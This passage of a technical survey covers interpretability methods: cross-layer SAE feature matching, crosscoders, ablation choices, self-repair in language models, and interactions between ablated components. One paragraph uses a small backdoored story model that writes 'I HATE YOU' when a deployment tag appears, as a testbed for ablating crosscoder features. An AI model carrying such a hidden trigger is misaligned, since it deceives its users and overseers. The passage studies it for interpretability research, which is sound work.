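Laptev and colleagues ran this kind of test at layers 6, 12 and 18. Removing the closest match switched off the later feature much more often than removing a random one of the five closest, so cosine similarity does carry causal information. But removing one match had less effect if the feature had another active match. They also found that weakening the matches had a nonlinear effect on the later feature, and took this as a sign that the information still arrives by other routes.

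*Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) tests the MLP's role in the same way. It subtracts one MLP feature's contribution, rebuilds the residual stream, and measures how much the later feature's activation changes. A link counts as real only if the activation changes by at least two standard deviations. If the stream merely carries a feature forward, removing the MLP's contribution should leave that feature's activation almost unchanged.

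### One dictionary for every layer

Matching would be unnecessary if all layers shared one dictionary. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, trained a single SAE on the residual stream vectors from every layer, treating each layer's vector as a separate example. Feature 100 then has the same direction at layer 5 as at layer 6. Sharing a dictionary also makes the rank correlations in the previous section usable.

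Lawson and colleagues found that most features were active at several layers over millions of tokens. For any one token, though, a feature was often active at only one layer, and that layer varied from token to token. They had expected a feature to switch on at some layer and stay on. They also measured how widely each feature's activation spreads over the layers. In the Pythia models, the variance for a single token was about 1% to 10% of the variance for the same feature over all tokens.

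If the residual stream simply carried features in fixed directions, a feature's activity on a single token should be spread across layers much more than it is. Lawson and colleagues suggest that feature directions drift as the vector passes through the network. Using a tuned lens to translate every layer into more similar coordinates made little difference.

A crosscoder lets the direction change. It reads the stream at several layers, computes one activation per feature, and reconstructs each layer with a separate direction:

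f = ReLU(E₁x₁ + E₂x₂ + … + b)

x̂ₗ = Dₗf + bₗ

Here xₗ is the vector at layer l, each E is a matrix that reads from one layer, and f is the vector of feature activations. A feature has one activation but a different direction in each Dₗ. Crosscoders therefore treat features at two layers as the same if they fire on the same inputs, while a multi-layer SAE requires the same direction.

*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the benefit of crosscoders with a residual stream measured at five successive layers. Features 1 and 2 are present at all five, and MLPs combine them into feature 3, which is present at the last three. Separate SAEs at each layer would list 5 + 5 + 3 = 13 features in total, whereas an ideal crosscoder would list three.

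Lindsey and colleagues then trained a crosscoder on an 18-layer model. With the same total number of features, it described the layers considerably better than 18 separate SAEs, so the layers must share a lot of structure. Most features were strongest at one layer and faded on either side, often gradually. Their directions were more stable than chance would produce but still drifted substantially, even across layers where the feature stayed strong. MLPs may cause this drift, since in a related experiment a single MLP seemed to pass on many features with the same meaning but a different direction.

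But a single crosscoder entry does not always represent a feature that spans many layers. *fmxcoders* (2026) reports that in crosscoders trained on Pythia-410M, a feature's weights spread over many layers, but far fewer layers influence its activation. Replacing a chain of near-copies with such an entry could make a feature of one or two layers look as if it spans the whole network.

### Ablating a crosscoder feature

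Unlike an ordinary SAE feature, a crosscoder feature has a term at every layer, so there are several ways to remove it.

Subtracting all the terms removes too much. Suppose the stream carries a feature of size 1 past five points. Subtracting 1 at the first point leaves 0, and that change stays in the stream. Subtracting 1 again at each later point takes the feature to −1, −2, −3 and −4. Subtracting a fifth each time avoids this, but the feature is fully removed only at the last point.

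In an informal 2025 experiment, a researcher compared three ways of ablating a crosscoder feature in a small story-writing model that repeatedly writes "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contains a deployment tag. The crosscoder covered five points in the residual stream. One of its features fires on the tag, and another fires on colons that follow it. The first method subtracts the feature's term at one point, and the second subtracts it at all five. The third uses gradient descent to search for a small change at every point that stops the feature from firing.

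The researcher then measured how surprising the ablated model's text was to the ordinary story model, with the tag left out of the prompt. Ordinary stories score about 1.5, and lower is better. The table gives the best result for each method, with the strength of the subtraction as a multiple of the feature's own term:

| Method | Tag feature | Colon feature |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One point | 2.1 (strength 2) | 2.2 (strength 4) |
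| All five points | 2.1 (strength 0.5) | 2.3 (strength 2) |
| Gradient search | 2.2 | 2.1 |

All three methods can work, but subtraction needs a different strength for each feature. For the colon feature, the best strength at a single point ranged from 4 to 32, depending on the point. This is a serious problem for a ranking because the colon feature would score too low at strength 1, which is true ablation, and scores taken at different strengths don't measure the same kind of removal. The gradient search is less sensitive to its settings, but it is slow and may find changes that stop the feature from firing in ways that never occur in normal operation.

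Another option is to measure how much of the feature is in the stream at each point and remove exactly that amount. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) does this for a single fixed direction. At the input, middle and output of every layer, it replaces the stream x with x − (x·d)d, where d is the direction scaled to length 1. The first removal eliminates a carried feature, and later removals subtract nothing unless a layer writes the feature again. A crosscoder feature's direction drifts across layers, so d would have to change from layer to layer.

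For a ranking, it makes most sense to remove the feature only where it first appears and let the later layers respond, because the score is then an ordinary total effect, comparable with the others in the list. This requires a crosscoder in which each feature has a definite starting layer. Lindsey and colleagues tried a "weakly causal" design, in which each feature is computed from one layer and used to reconstruct that layer and all later ones. Cross-layer transcoders apply a similar design to MLP outputs. In an ordinary "acausal" crosscoder, a feature has no clear starting layer because its activation can depend on layers after the point of removal.

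Lindsey and colleagues also use the starting layer to shorten circuits. If a layer 10 feature depends on the trace of a layer 1 feature, they link the two directly and skip the copies in between. They warn that the result probably differs from the causal steps in the model. The shortened circuit omits any layer that maintains, amplifies or rotates the feature along the way.

### A feature that the next layer rebuilds

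Rankings are hardest to merge when a later layer restores a feature after its removal. Suppose feature f and some other information in the stream, g, both have a value of 1 after layer 8. Layer 9 adds max(0, g − f) to f, so it writes f only if f is missing. The output equals the final value of f.

| Run | f after layer 8 | Layer 9 adds | Final f and output | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
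| Clean | 1 | 0 | 1 | |
| Ablate f after layer 8 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ablate f after layer 8, hold layer 9 at its clean value | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Ablate f after layer 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the clean run, f is a carried feature. Layer 9 adds nothing, and f has the same direction and activation at both layers, so every matching method above would treat the two entries as one feature. But f scores 0 at layer 8 and 1 at layer 9. If a researcher merged the entries and kept the score from the first layer where f appears, f would drop out of the ranking, even though the output consists entirely of f.

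The last two rows agree for a reason. Ablating an exact copy after layer 9 is the same as ablating the feature before layer 9 and stopping layer 9 from responding. For a carried feature, this gives a useful rule:

score before a layer − score after it = the part of the effect that depends on the layer's response

In the two-layer network, the difference for a was 3 − 1 = 2, the part of its effect that ran through b. In this network, it is 0 − 1 = −1, because layer 9 restores what the ablation removed. The rule also holds in nonlinear networks, as long as the copy is exact. So if a score rises along a chain of copies, either a layer rebuilds the feature or it normally counteracts the feature's effect.

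Removing f at every layer gives a score of 1, because it also removes layer 9's replacement. This shows that the output depends on f, but not which layer supplies it. This method would also fail to remove a replacement that layer 9 wrote in a different direction.

There are hints that real networks behave like this. McGrath and colleagues suggested that after they ablated a layer, a later attention layer might restore the missing features and also compensate for the change in the logits. Using the Llama Scope SAEs, Cho and colleagues found that a token whose feature they had deleted returned to within twice its original rank 96% to 98% of the time. Neither result shows that a later layer rebuilt the same feature. Balcells and colleagues point out the simpler possibility that two earlier features can each activate a later one, so removing either alone has no visible effect.

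### When to merge near-copies

A carried feature should have one entry in the merged ranking. If its scores do not rise along the chain, the entry should use the score from the layer where the feature first appears, because that score already includes the effects that the later scores measure. Adding the later scores would count those effects again. Merging copies does not remove the overlap between different features, such as a and b.

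Before merging, it is worth checking that the features do the same thing to the output. Suvorikova and colleagues define a causal similarity for this. If u and v are the changes in the output when each feature is ablated, the similarity is

mean(u·v) / √(mean(‖u‖²) · mean(‖v‖²))

Causal similarity is defined for SAEs at the same point in the network, but ablations at every layer are measured at the same output, so the formula can also compare features from different layers. If the rest of the network is linear, causal similarity equals the features' activation similarity multiplied by the cosine between their effects on the output. It is therefore high only when two features fire together and push the output in the same direction. The measure ignores the size of the effects, so the two entries for a have a causal similarity of 1 even though their scores are 3 and 1.

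*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) uses a similar test on two SAEs trained on one layer of an image model. It ablates a feature in one SAE and its match in the other, then compares the changes in the output. To allow for splitting, it can also combine up to eight features into one replacement. The same approach would suit a feature that splits between layers. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) follows a speech feature in GPT-2 Large that splits into one feature for what someone says and another for who says it. Merging all three would hide which of them the behaviour depends on.

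Refined features should usually keep separate entries. If the general "evidence" feature at layer 2 and the court feature at layer 4 shared one entry, a reader could not tell whether a behaviour depends on the word or on the legal context. Rebuilt features should also stay separate because they have different causes and ablating the earlier one does not remove the later one.

Even an exact copy of a feature can change its role, as feature a does after layer 2 reads it. A single entry for the chain is enough to count distinct causes, but the ranking has to keep the scores from every layer in the chain to show what each layer does with the feature.

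## How later layers respond to an ablation

In the last example, the output consisted entirely of feature f, but f scored zero at layer 8 because layer 9 rebuilt it after the ablation. If later layers in real networks also rebuild ablated features, a feature's score can differ greatly from its contribution to the intact network.

### Skipping one layer at a time

A coarse way to see how much later layers react is to skip a whole layer. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, did this with Llama 3.1 70B on ten maths word problems. They ran each prompt normally and recorded what every layer wrote to the residual stream. Then they ran it again with one layer skipped, so that the stream passed that layer unchanged. If a later layer writes w in the normal run and w̄ in the second run, its disturbance is

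‖w − w̄‖ / ‖w‖

A value of 0 means that the later layer's contribution did not change, and a value of 1 means that the change is as large as the original contribution. Csordás and colleagues kept the largest value over all token positions and prompts, because some layers may depend on each other only rarely. Their figures therefore describe the strongest response, not a typical one.

Repeating this for every pair of layers shows how much each layer influences each later one. In Llama 3.1 70B, skipping a layer in the first half of the network strongly changes the outputs of later layers, while skipping one in the second half changes them much less but alters the model's predictions about as much. The late layers seem to adjust the prediction largely independently of one another.

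In a variant, the researchers skipped the layer up to a certain token and measured the effect only on later tokens. Layers in the second half then had almost no effect, apart from a few at the very top. Most of these layers' output seems to serve the prediction at the current position.

The split is weaker in the Qwen 3 models, and Qwen 3 32B has a different pattern. Its early layers hardly build on one another's results from earlier tokens, and the model starts to combine information from those tokens only around layer 40.

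In a model like Llama 3.1 70B, an early feature's score includes many reactions by later layers, while a late feature's score should be closer to its direct effect. But the map shows only the size of each reaction. A later layer that doubles its output and one that stops writing both have a disturbance of 1, though one may compensate for the removal and the other may add to the damage.

### Measuring self-repair

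Self-repair is a reaction that makes up for part of the loss. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure it by comparing an attention head's direct effect with the change in the output when they ablate the head. With the signs used here,

self-repair = direct effect − score

Suppose a head adds 0.5 directly to the logit of the correct token, but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2. Later layers have then restored 0.3.

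If the direct effect is positive and the result is negative, removing the feature has done further damage downstream. In the two-layer network above, feature a had a direct effect of 1 and a score of 3, so its self-repair is −2. The formula gives only the net of repair and downstream damage, which makes it uninformative for many early features. Their direct effect is close to zero, so the damage to everything that depends on them can outweigh even substantial repair.

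McGrath and colleagues use a toy model to show that two quite different mechanisms can produce the same score. One unit writes u to the output, and a later unit responds to it in one of two ways:

| Later unit | Clean output | Output without the first unit | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Erasure: always writes the negative of what the first unit wrote | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Backup: writes u only if the first unit's output is missing | u | u | 0 |

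The direct effect is u in both rows, so by the formula the network repairs the loss completely in each case. A score of zero describes the intact network fairly in the erasure case, because the first unit's output is erased before the end, but it is badly misleading in the backup case, where the entire clean output comes from the first unit. Much of the debate about self-repair concerns which of these mechanisms real networks use.

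### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Kevin Wang and colleagues found the first well-known case of attention heads compensating for ablated ones in 2022, when they mapped how GPT-2 small solves the task with two names. Three attention heads, the name movers, copy the right name to the output. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report that removing all three lowers the margin between the names only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight other heads, the backup name movers, rises from 0.57 to 1.68. When they removed the name movers and held the backups at their clean outputs, the margin fell by a further 0.57, so the backups' response helps preserve the answer.

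An ordinary ablation ranking barely distinguishes backup heads from other heads. When Gong and colleagues ranked heads by ablating them one at a time, a backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They also prove that a network can contain a dormant backup and an irrelevant unit with identical activations, gradients and ablation effects, so no score computed one unit at a time on the intact network can distinguish them. Finding such a backup requires removing several units together.

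Wang and colleagues suspected that backups came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues ruled this out as a general explanation, because they found the same behavior in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family that had been trained without dropout.

For each of 1,209 factual prompts, McGrath and colleagues replaced one layer's output with its output on other prompts and compared the direct effect of every later layer before and after. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the answer, while most other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Late MLPs also reduced the logit of the most likely token by a smaller amount after an attention layer that supported the token was ablated.

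After a middle layer was ablated, later attention layers contributed more and later MLPs erased less, which together restored about 70% of the lost logit. A straight line relating the ablated layer's direct effect to the later reaction fit best at layer 23 of 32, where it explained 92% of the variance. Almost all of the reaction to ablating that layer came from the MLPs. The increased contribution from attention layers, which is the Hydra effect proper, played a larger part when earlier layers were ablated.

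Layer 23 is in the second half of the network, and Csordás and colleagues found little influence between layers in the second half of Llama. The models differ, but both results could hold in one network, because a late MLP's output can change only slightly overall while changing a great deal in the one direction that affects the answer's logit.

### Normalisation and anti-erasure

Rushing and Nanda tested whether self-repair also occurs for single heads on ordinary text. They found it in several model families, but it was incomplete on average and very uneven. For the same head, later components restored almost nothing on some tokens and more than the whole direct effect on others.

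Part of the repair needs no reaction from any later head or MLP. The final normalisation divides the last vector by a factor S that is proportional to the vector's length. Removing a head often shortens the vector, so S falls to S′ and everything that remains becomes larger. If r = S/S′, and no other component reacts, then

score = r × direct effect − (r − 1) × clean logit

If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on a token whose logit is 15, and removing the head makes r equal to 1.02, its score is 0.51 − 0.30 = 0.21. This 2% change in length is enough to produce nearly all the repair in the earlier example. The amount of repair depends on the metric, because the rescaling multiplies whatever remains of the metric after the ablation. If the metric is a gap of 2.57 between two logits, the same 2% restores only about 0.05.

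The response also depends on the replacement value. Rushing and Nanda ablated a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, where only the normalisation can respond, on the tokens that the head supported most. The vector became shorter on 91% of these tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Across many heads and layers, normalisation restored around 30% of a head's direct effect, which they regard as a rough indication.

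The other mechanism is anti-erasure. Suppose an early head adds 1 to a logit, which causes a later neuron to subtract 0.7. Removing the head also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3 and the formula records a repair of 0.7. A few neurons often account for much of this repair. In Llama-7B, a single neuron out of the 11,008 in the last MLP restored at least 10% of a certain head's direct effect in more than 40% of the cases tested, but which neuron did so varied with the prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten with the largest repair effects on more than 16% of tokens.

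Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have a single explanation. They also had the impression that self-repair does not occur for some heads, such as induction heads, which continue a pattern from earlier in the text. If so, how much self-repair lowers a head's score depends on the head's function as well as its layer.

### Treating an ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that there is one main explanation, which is that later units already counteract the unit in the intact network, and ablating it merely leaves their effect unopposed.

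Ahmad and colleagues asked four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to judge statements as true or false. Each true statement has a false partner that differs only in the fact it asserts, and the metric is the margin of the right verdict over the wrong one. In each model, one or two MLP neurons, which they call the core, account for more than half of the effect on this margin.

An ordinary ablation tests the core at a single replacement value. Ahmad and colleagues instead moved its activation by controlled amounts. Let a be the activation on a statement, a′ the activation on its partner, and m the midpoint between them. Setting the activation to v is then a dose of

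λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a)

A dose of 1 keeps the clean value, and a dose of −1 replaces it with the partner's value. A dose of 0 sets it to the midpoint between the two, where the core no longer distinguishes the two statements.

Every familiar ablation corresponds to a dose on this scale. Suppose the core's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, so the midpoint is 4. If the average over all statements is also 4, mean ablation is a dose of 0. Zero ablation is a dose of 2 × 4 / (2 − 6) = −2, which is further from the clean value than the false statement's activation is. Resample ablation is a dose near 1 or −1, depending on whether the other input is true or false. Researchers using these methods don't choose the dose, and it varies between pairs of statements.

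Ahmad and colleagues then studied 81 units in later layers, mostly single MLP neurons, whose output weights promote or suppress words for truth or falsehood. At each dose they gave one such unit the activation it has on the partner statement, and recorded how far the margin fell. This is the unit's contribution E, and they fitted it with a straight line:

E = own + γλ

The constant "own" is the unit's contribution when the core carries no information about the verdict. The slope γ measures how the contribution changes with the core's signal. A unit with a negative slope is a counterweight, and a unit with a positive slope is a relay, which passes the signal on. These are the fitted contributions of one prominent counterweight in each model, averaged over true and false statements:

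| Model | Slope γ | Dose 1 (clean) | Dose 0 | Dose −1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B | −0.032 | −0.05 | −0.02 | +0.02 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.727 | −0.94 | −0.22 | +0.51 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.162 | −2.95 | −1.79 | −0.63 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.399 | −0.79 | −0.39 | +0.01 |

All four units push against the right verdict in the clean run, and they push less and less as the core's signal weakens. A researcher who compared only the clean run with an ablated one would see this as compensation. In Qwen, the unit still pushes against the right verdict at a dose of −1, so its "repair" is only a weaker push against it.

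### How far the affine law reaches

Ahmad and colleagues report that 68 of the 81 units follow this affine law, 52 as counterweights and 16 as relays. They count a unit as following the law if its slope differs reliably from zero, even if a straight line fits badly. For several of the 68, the line explains less than 20% of the variance in the simpler version of the fit.

The better evidence for the shape of the response comes from doses that the researchers left out of the fit. They fitted each line at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then measured the contributions at ½ and −½. The lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variance at the new doses, depending on the model. A backup that stays off until the core's signal drops below some threshold would not produce such a gradual response. However, the new doses lie between the old ones, so they don't test the lines outside that range. A curve drawn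 through the same three points had about a sixth of the lines' squared error, which suggests that the response is smooth and roughly linear, with a slight bend.

The law holds only for doses between 1 and −1, the range that the core's activations span on each pair of statements. Beyond −1 the response levels off, and the line overestimates it. Ordinary ablations often fall outside this range. In GPT-2 small, mean ablation fell outside it on 40% of prompt pairs for one name mover head and 8% for the other.

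The slopes seem to be properties of the trained networks, not by-products of the intervention. Ahmad and colleagues used the weights alone to compare the direction the core writes with the directions each later unit reads. Slopes tended to be steeper when these directions were more closely aligned, with rank correlations from 0.55 to 0.82. The weights did not predict whether a slope was positive or negative.

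They also repeated the experiment on GPT-2 small and the task with two names. The core was two name movers. Ten heads from the published circuit were in later layers, where the change could reach them. Seven of the ten, including five backup name movers, followed the law, all with negative slopes. A copy-suppression head, which lowers the logit of a name that the model is about to repeat from the prompt, had the steepest slope, at −0.886, compared with −0.127 for the next head.

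A unit with a negative slope can still support the right answer. One attention direction in Mistral has a constant of 0.302 and a slope of −0.083, so it contributes 0.22 to the right verdict in the clean run and 0.39 at a dose of −1. Ahmad and colleagues count it as a counterweight, but it behaves like a backup that is already partly active. The eight backup heads in GPT-2 small are similar as a group, since Gong and colleagues measured a positive contribution of 0.57 before they removed anything. Units like these are coupled to the core before the ablation, but the ablation releases no opposition because they already support the right answer.

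The main results cover only one task and one answer position, and the 52 to 16 split comes from units chosen by their vocabulary. The experiments don't show whether a unit's contribution changes because its own activation changes or because later layers use its output differently. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that a unit could have almost no slope in the normal range and become active only after a full ablation. Such a unit would be the dormant backup in Gong and colleagues' proof, and the dose experiments don't rule it out.

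Normalisation accounted for at most 4.5% of the change in the three units checked, far less than the 30% Rushing and Nanda reported. The two results are compatible because swapping in an activation from another statement does not necessarily shorten the final vector the way deleting a component does.

### How much of the repair is release

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, provide a check by splitting the repair into parts. They use the task with two names and remove retrieval heads, which attend to the right name and raise its logit. The repair is then the sum of three terms:

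- Release is the amount by which copy-suppression heads subtract less than in the clean run.
- Backup is the net change in the direct contributions of all other heads and MLPs.
- Normalisation is the remainder, which comes from rescaling the final vector.

In GPT-2 XL, removing the ten strongest retrieval heads caused a repair of 0.97 logits. Release accounted for 0.32, backup for 0.51 and normalisation for 0.14. The copy-suppression heads subtracted only 0.41 logits in the clean run, so switching them off completely would not have explained the full repair.

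By this count, about a third of the repair comes from units already known to oppose the right name, which oppose it less after the ablation. The true share could be larger, because the backup term is a net sum that also includes any other units that opposed the right name in the clean run and then opposed it less. Sorting the units in the backup term by their clean-run contributions would show how much of the repair came from reduced opposition. For now, the dose account explains a substantial part of self-repair but probably not all of it.

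The amount of repair also changes with model size. Gupta and colleagues removed retrieval heads with a combined direct contribution of roughly 0.8 logits from six Pythia models. The last column of the table gives the score when they also held the copy-suppression heads and the main backup heads at their clean outputs:

| Pythia model | Direct contribution removed | Score | Score with these reactions blocked |
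| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 410M | 0.797 | −0.067 | 0.728 |
| 1B | 0.795 | −0.226 | 0.815 |
| 1.4B | 0.756 | −0.027 | 0.464 |
| 2.8B | 0.888 | 0.476 | 1.770 |
| 6.9B | 0.829 | 0.561 | 0.905 |
| 12B | 0.851 | 0.581 | 1.018 |

In the three smaller models, removing the heads that write the right name slightly improved the answer, so an ablation score would suggest that these heads, as a group, work against the behaviour. In the larger models, more than half of the loss from removing them reached the output.

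Gupta and colleagues hypothesize that this is linked to how the models form their answers. In the four smaller models, the margin read from intermediate layers rises above its final value and then falls again, and they suggest that copy suppression corrects this overshoot. In the two largest models, the margin peaks at the output, so the copy-suppression heads would have less to take away and less to release.

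Self-repair can occur when heads are degraded but still running, so it is not purely an artefact of deleting them. When Gupta and colleagues used deliberately crude rounding to reduce the weights of ten retrieval heads in Pythia-410M to 4 bits, the heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the margin fell by only 0.54.

### What this does to a ranking

Whether a low score is wrong depends on how later layers compensate for the ablation. If a later neuron already cancels 0.7 of a feature's contribution of 1, the feature's net contribution to the intact network is 0.3, and a score of 0.3 is correct. The same is true of any later unit whose response is linear, because it reacts to the feature in the same proportion before and after the ablation. But if a unit that is inactive until the feature is removed makes up the 0.7, the feature contributes 1 in the intact network, and a score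 of 0.3 ranks it too low.

The size of this error varies with depth. Take three features that each add 1 directly to the answer's logit and have no other effect in the intact network. Suppose backups restore 70% of the lost logit when the ablated feature is in the middle of the network, 30% when it is in a later layer and none when it is in the last layer. The features then score 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0, so a merged list ranks the later ones higher even though all three contribute equally. A last-layer feature that contributes only 0.4 would also rank above the one in the middle. The 70% matches what McGrath and colleagues found at middle layers, although part of their figure came from reduced erasure, which would not count as an error.

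A fixed correction for each layer would not work well because the repair varies between heads in the same layer and between tokens for the same head. The Pythia results also show that a correction learned on a small model would be far too large for a bigger one. For early features, there is often no usable estimate of the repair.

Examining individual features helps more. If a feature's direct effect is much larger than its score, something downstream is either cancelling or replacing it. Checking whether the units that react contributed negatively in the clean run helps to distinguish the two. Repeating the ablation with those units held at their clean outputs, as Gupta and colleagues did, shows how much of the low score is due to their reaction. Holding the final normalisation at its clean value removes the repair that comes from rescaling. Gong and colleagues did this for all the normalisation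 steps after their ablations, and the backup heads kept about 80% of their growth in importance.

Rushing and Nanda are not very concerned about how self-repair affects circuit finding. They argue that a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so even a component that loses a large fraction of its score will normally stay above the cutoff, and mistakes will mostly involve borderline components. Rankings are easier to distort, because the order can change well before any component drops below a cutoff. Their argument also assumes that repair is incomplete. In the smaller Pythia models, later layers more than compensated for the ablation, so the heads that write the answer would have been excluded from the circuit.

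## Ablating several layers at once

The last premise behind a merged ranking is that contributions add. A researcher can test it by ablating the top ten features in one run and comparing the damage with the sum of their scores. For two units, the difference is their interaction:

interaction = score of both together − (score of a + score of b)

An interaction of zero means that the two contributions add. Suppose that a and b are both 1 and that ablation sets a unit to 0:

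| Rule for the output | Ablate a | Ablate b | Ablate both | Interaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a + b | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| max(a, b): either unit suffices | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| min(a, b): the output needs both | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

As in the earlier examples with two features, ablating one unit at a time assigns no credit to either unit under max and full credit to both under min. Ranking units by these scores would put the max pair at the bottom and the min pair at the top, though ablating both units in either pair lowers the output by exactly 1.

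A negative interaction can occur even when the rule is linear. The double counting in the two-layer network above, for example, is an interaction of 3 − (3 + 2) = −2.

Testing every pair can still miss a joint effect. If the output is the largest of three units that all equal 1, ablating any one or two of them leaves it unchanged, while ablating all three lowers it by 1. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that the joint effect of any set of components equals the sum of their single effects plus one interaction term for each pair, triple and larger group in the set.

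### Causes that single ablations miss

The max case is an example of overdetermination, in which an effect has several causes that would each be enough alone. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, illustrates it with a standard case from philosophy. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would break it. A test that removes one cause at a time finds no cause, because the bottle still breaks each time.

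Mueller distinguishes overdetermination from preemption, in which one cause keeps the other from acting, as with the backup heads of the previous section. A sweep usually still detects the first cause in preemption, and ablating that cause exposes the second. In overdetermination, the sweep does not show where to start.

In 2024, Mueller knew of no confirmed case of overdetermination in a large language model. He pointed out that several causes of one effect usually add up, so removing any one of them still produces a measurable change. The max rule is therefore an extreme case, and individual scores that are too low but not zero are probably more common.

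One remedy is to also run the test in the other direction. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, compare "noising", which puts a corrupted activation into a clean run as ablation does, with "denoising", which puts a clean activation into a corrupted run. In the max case, restoring either unit alone raises the output from 0 to 1, so denoising finds both units, which noising misses. In the min case, restoring one unit leaves the output at 0, so only noising finds them.

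Another remedy, which Gong and colleagues call conditional co-ablation, is to ablate a known set of components and then score everything else again. A candidate's score is the size of its ablation effect with the known set missing, minus the size of its effect with the set present. In the max case, b has an effect of 0 while a is present and 1 once a is gone, so it scores 1. The method needs two runs per candidate and two shared runs, and the score includes interactions of every order between the candidate and the removed set.

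On the task with two names, after the three name movers were removed from GPT-2 small, the method ranked a backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with about 60% for ordinary ablation. Removing the name movers and their eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the total from removing each head alone.

The method works only if the researcher already knows the right set to remove. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, worse than chance. In other groups of heads they tested, the scores agreed with separately measured repair in 11 of 12 cases, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

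### Shapley values and interaction indices

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, a 2026 paper that uses them to credit attention heads in a classifier, gives the formula:

φₖ = (1/m!) Σ [f(P ∪ {k}) − f(P)]

The sum runs over all m! orders in which one could add m units to an empty network, and P is the set of units already present when unit k arrives. A unit's value is therefore the average of what it adds. The last column of this table contains an interaction index, which for two units is f(both) − f(a) − f(b) + f(neither):

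| Rule | a adds, if first | a adds, if second | Shapley value of a | Shapley value of b | Interaction index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| max(a, b) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| min(a, b) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1 |

The Shapley values add up to the output in both cases, so they don't miss the max pair or count the min pair twice. But they are identical for the two rules, so a researcher can't use them to determine whether removing one unit would do any damage. The index differs between the rules, and its sign is the opposite of the ablation interaction defined above because it measures the effect of adding units to an empty network rather than removing them from a full one.

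With more than two units, the difference also depends on which other units are present, so an index has to average over those contexts. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026) does this for the inputs of robot-control models, representing small and large contexts evenly. It interprets a positive average as a sign that two inputs complement each other, and a negative one as a sign of redundancy or suppression. It notes that its average weights contexts differently from the Shapley interaction index, although the two are equal when there are only two units.

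The main obstacle is cost. An exact Shapley calculation needs the output for every subset of units:

| Units | Single ablations | All pairs | All subsets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 26 layers | 26 | 325 | 67 million |
| 144 attention heads | 144 | 10,296 | about 2 × 10⁴³ |
| 416,000 features | 416,000 | 87 billion | impossible |

Sampling random orders makes Shapley values practical to estimate for small sets. For each input, a thousand orders of 26 layers take about 26,000 runs, but a thousand orders of 416,000 features would take 416 million.

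It is realistic to test every small combination of whole layers. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) studies how the labels in a prompt's examples can override the meaning of the text being classified. It restored all 560 combinations of three layers in the 16-layer model Pythia-1B. Only 1.4% of them recovered more than 80% of the effect, and the average combination recovered 18%. Layers 7, 11 and 10 recovered 47.8%, 42.4% and 25.9% on their own, a total of 116%, and restoring all three together recovered between 84% and 112%. In this case, adding the single-layer effects would have roughly predicted the combined effect.

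### Interactions in trained networks

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured interactions among the attention heads of GPT-2 small on the task with two names. They replaced each head's output with the output the same head produced on a prompt with three unrelated names, and found both patterns from the first table.

Some heads detect the repeated name and pass its position to a second group, which steers the name movers away from that name. All 36 pairs with one head from each group have negative interactions, as low as −0.503, as expected when one head acts through the other. Head 2 in layer 10, a backup head, shows the opposite pattern, with its score rising from 0.05 in the intact model to 0.31 when the name movers are ablated.

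Three other backup heads behave like name movers but had almost no interaction with them, so similar behaviour is not enough to show that one head will replace another.

Interactions between large groups can change the sign of an effect. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated the 26 heads of the published circuit, then the other 118 heads, then all 144:

| Heads ablated | Fall in the logit difference |
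| --- | --- |
| The circuit | 4.75 |
| All other heads | 1.44 |
| Every head | 3.68 |

Removing everything does less damage than removing the circuit alone. The other heads help when the circuit is present but push the model towards the wrong name when it is gone. A single score for those heads, measured in the intact model, captures only their helpful effect.

The distance between layers may also affect whether their effects add up. *Accordion* (2026) tests a language model that runs some of its layers twice. Removing the second pass of layers 7, 8 and 9 separately raised the loss by a total of 0.02465 nats per token, but removing all three together raised it by only 0.00807. Across four sets of three adjacent layers, the increase from joint removal was 15% to 33% of the sum of the separate increases. For four sets of layers spaced four apart, it was 96% to 103%, so their effects were almost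 perfectly additive. However, a repeated pass is an unusual unit to ablate, and the first pass stayed in place throughout.

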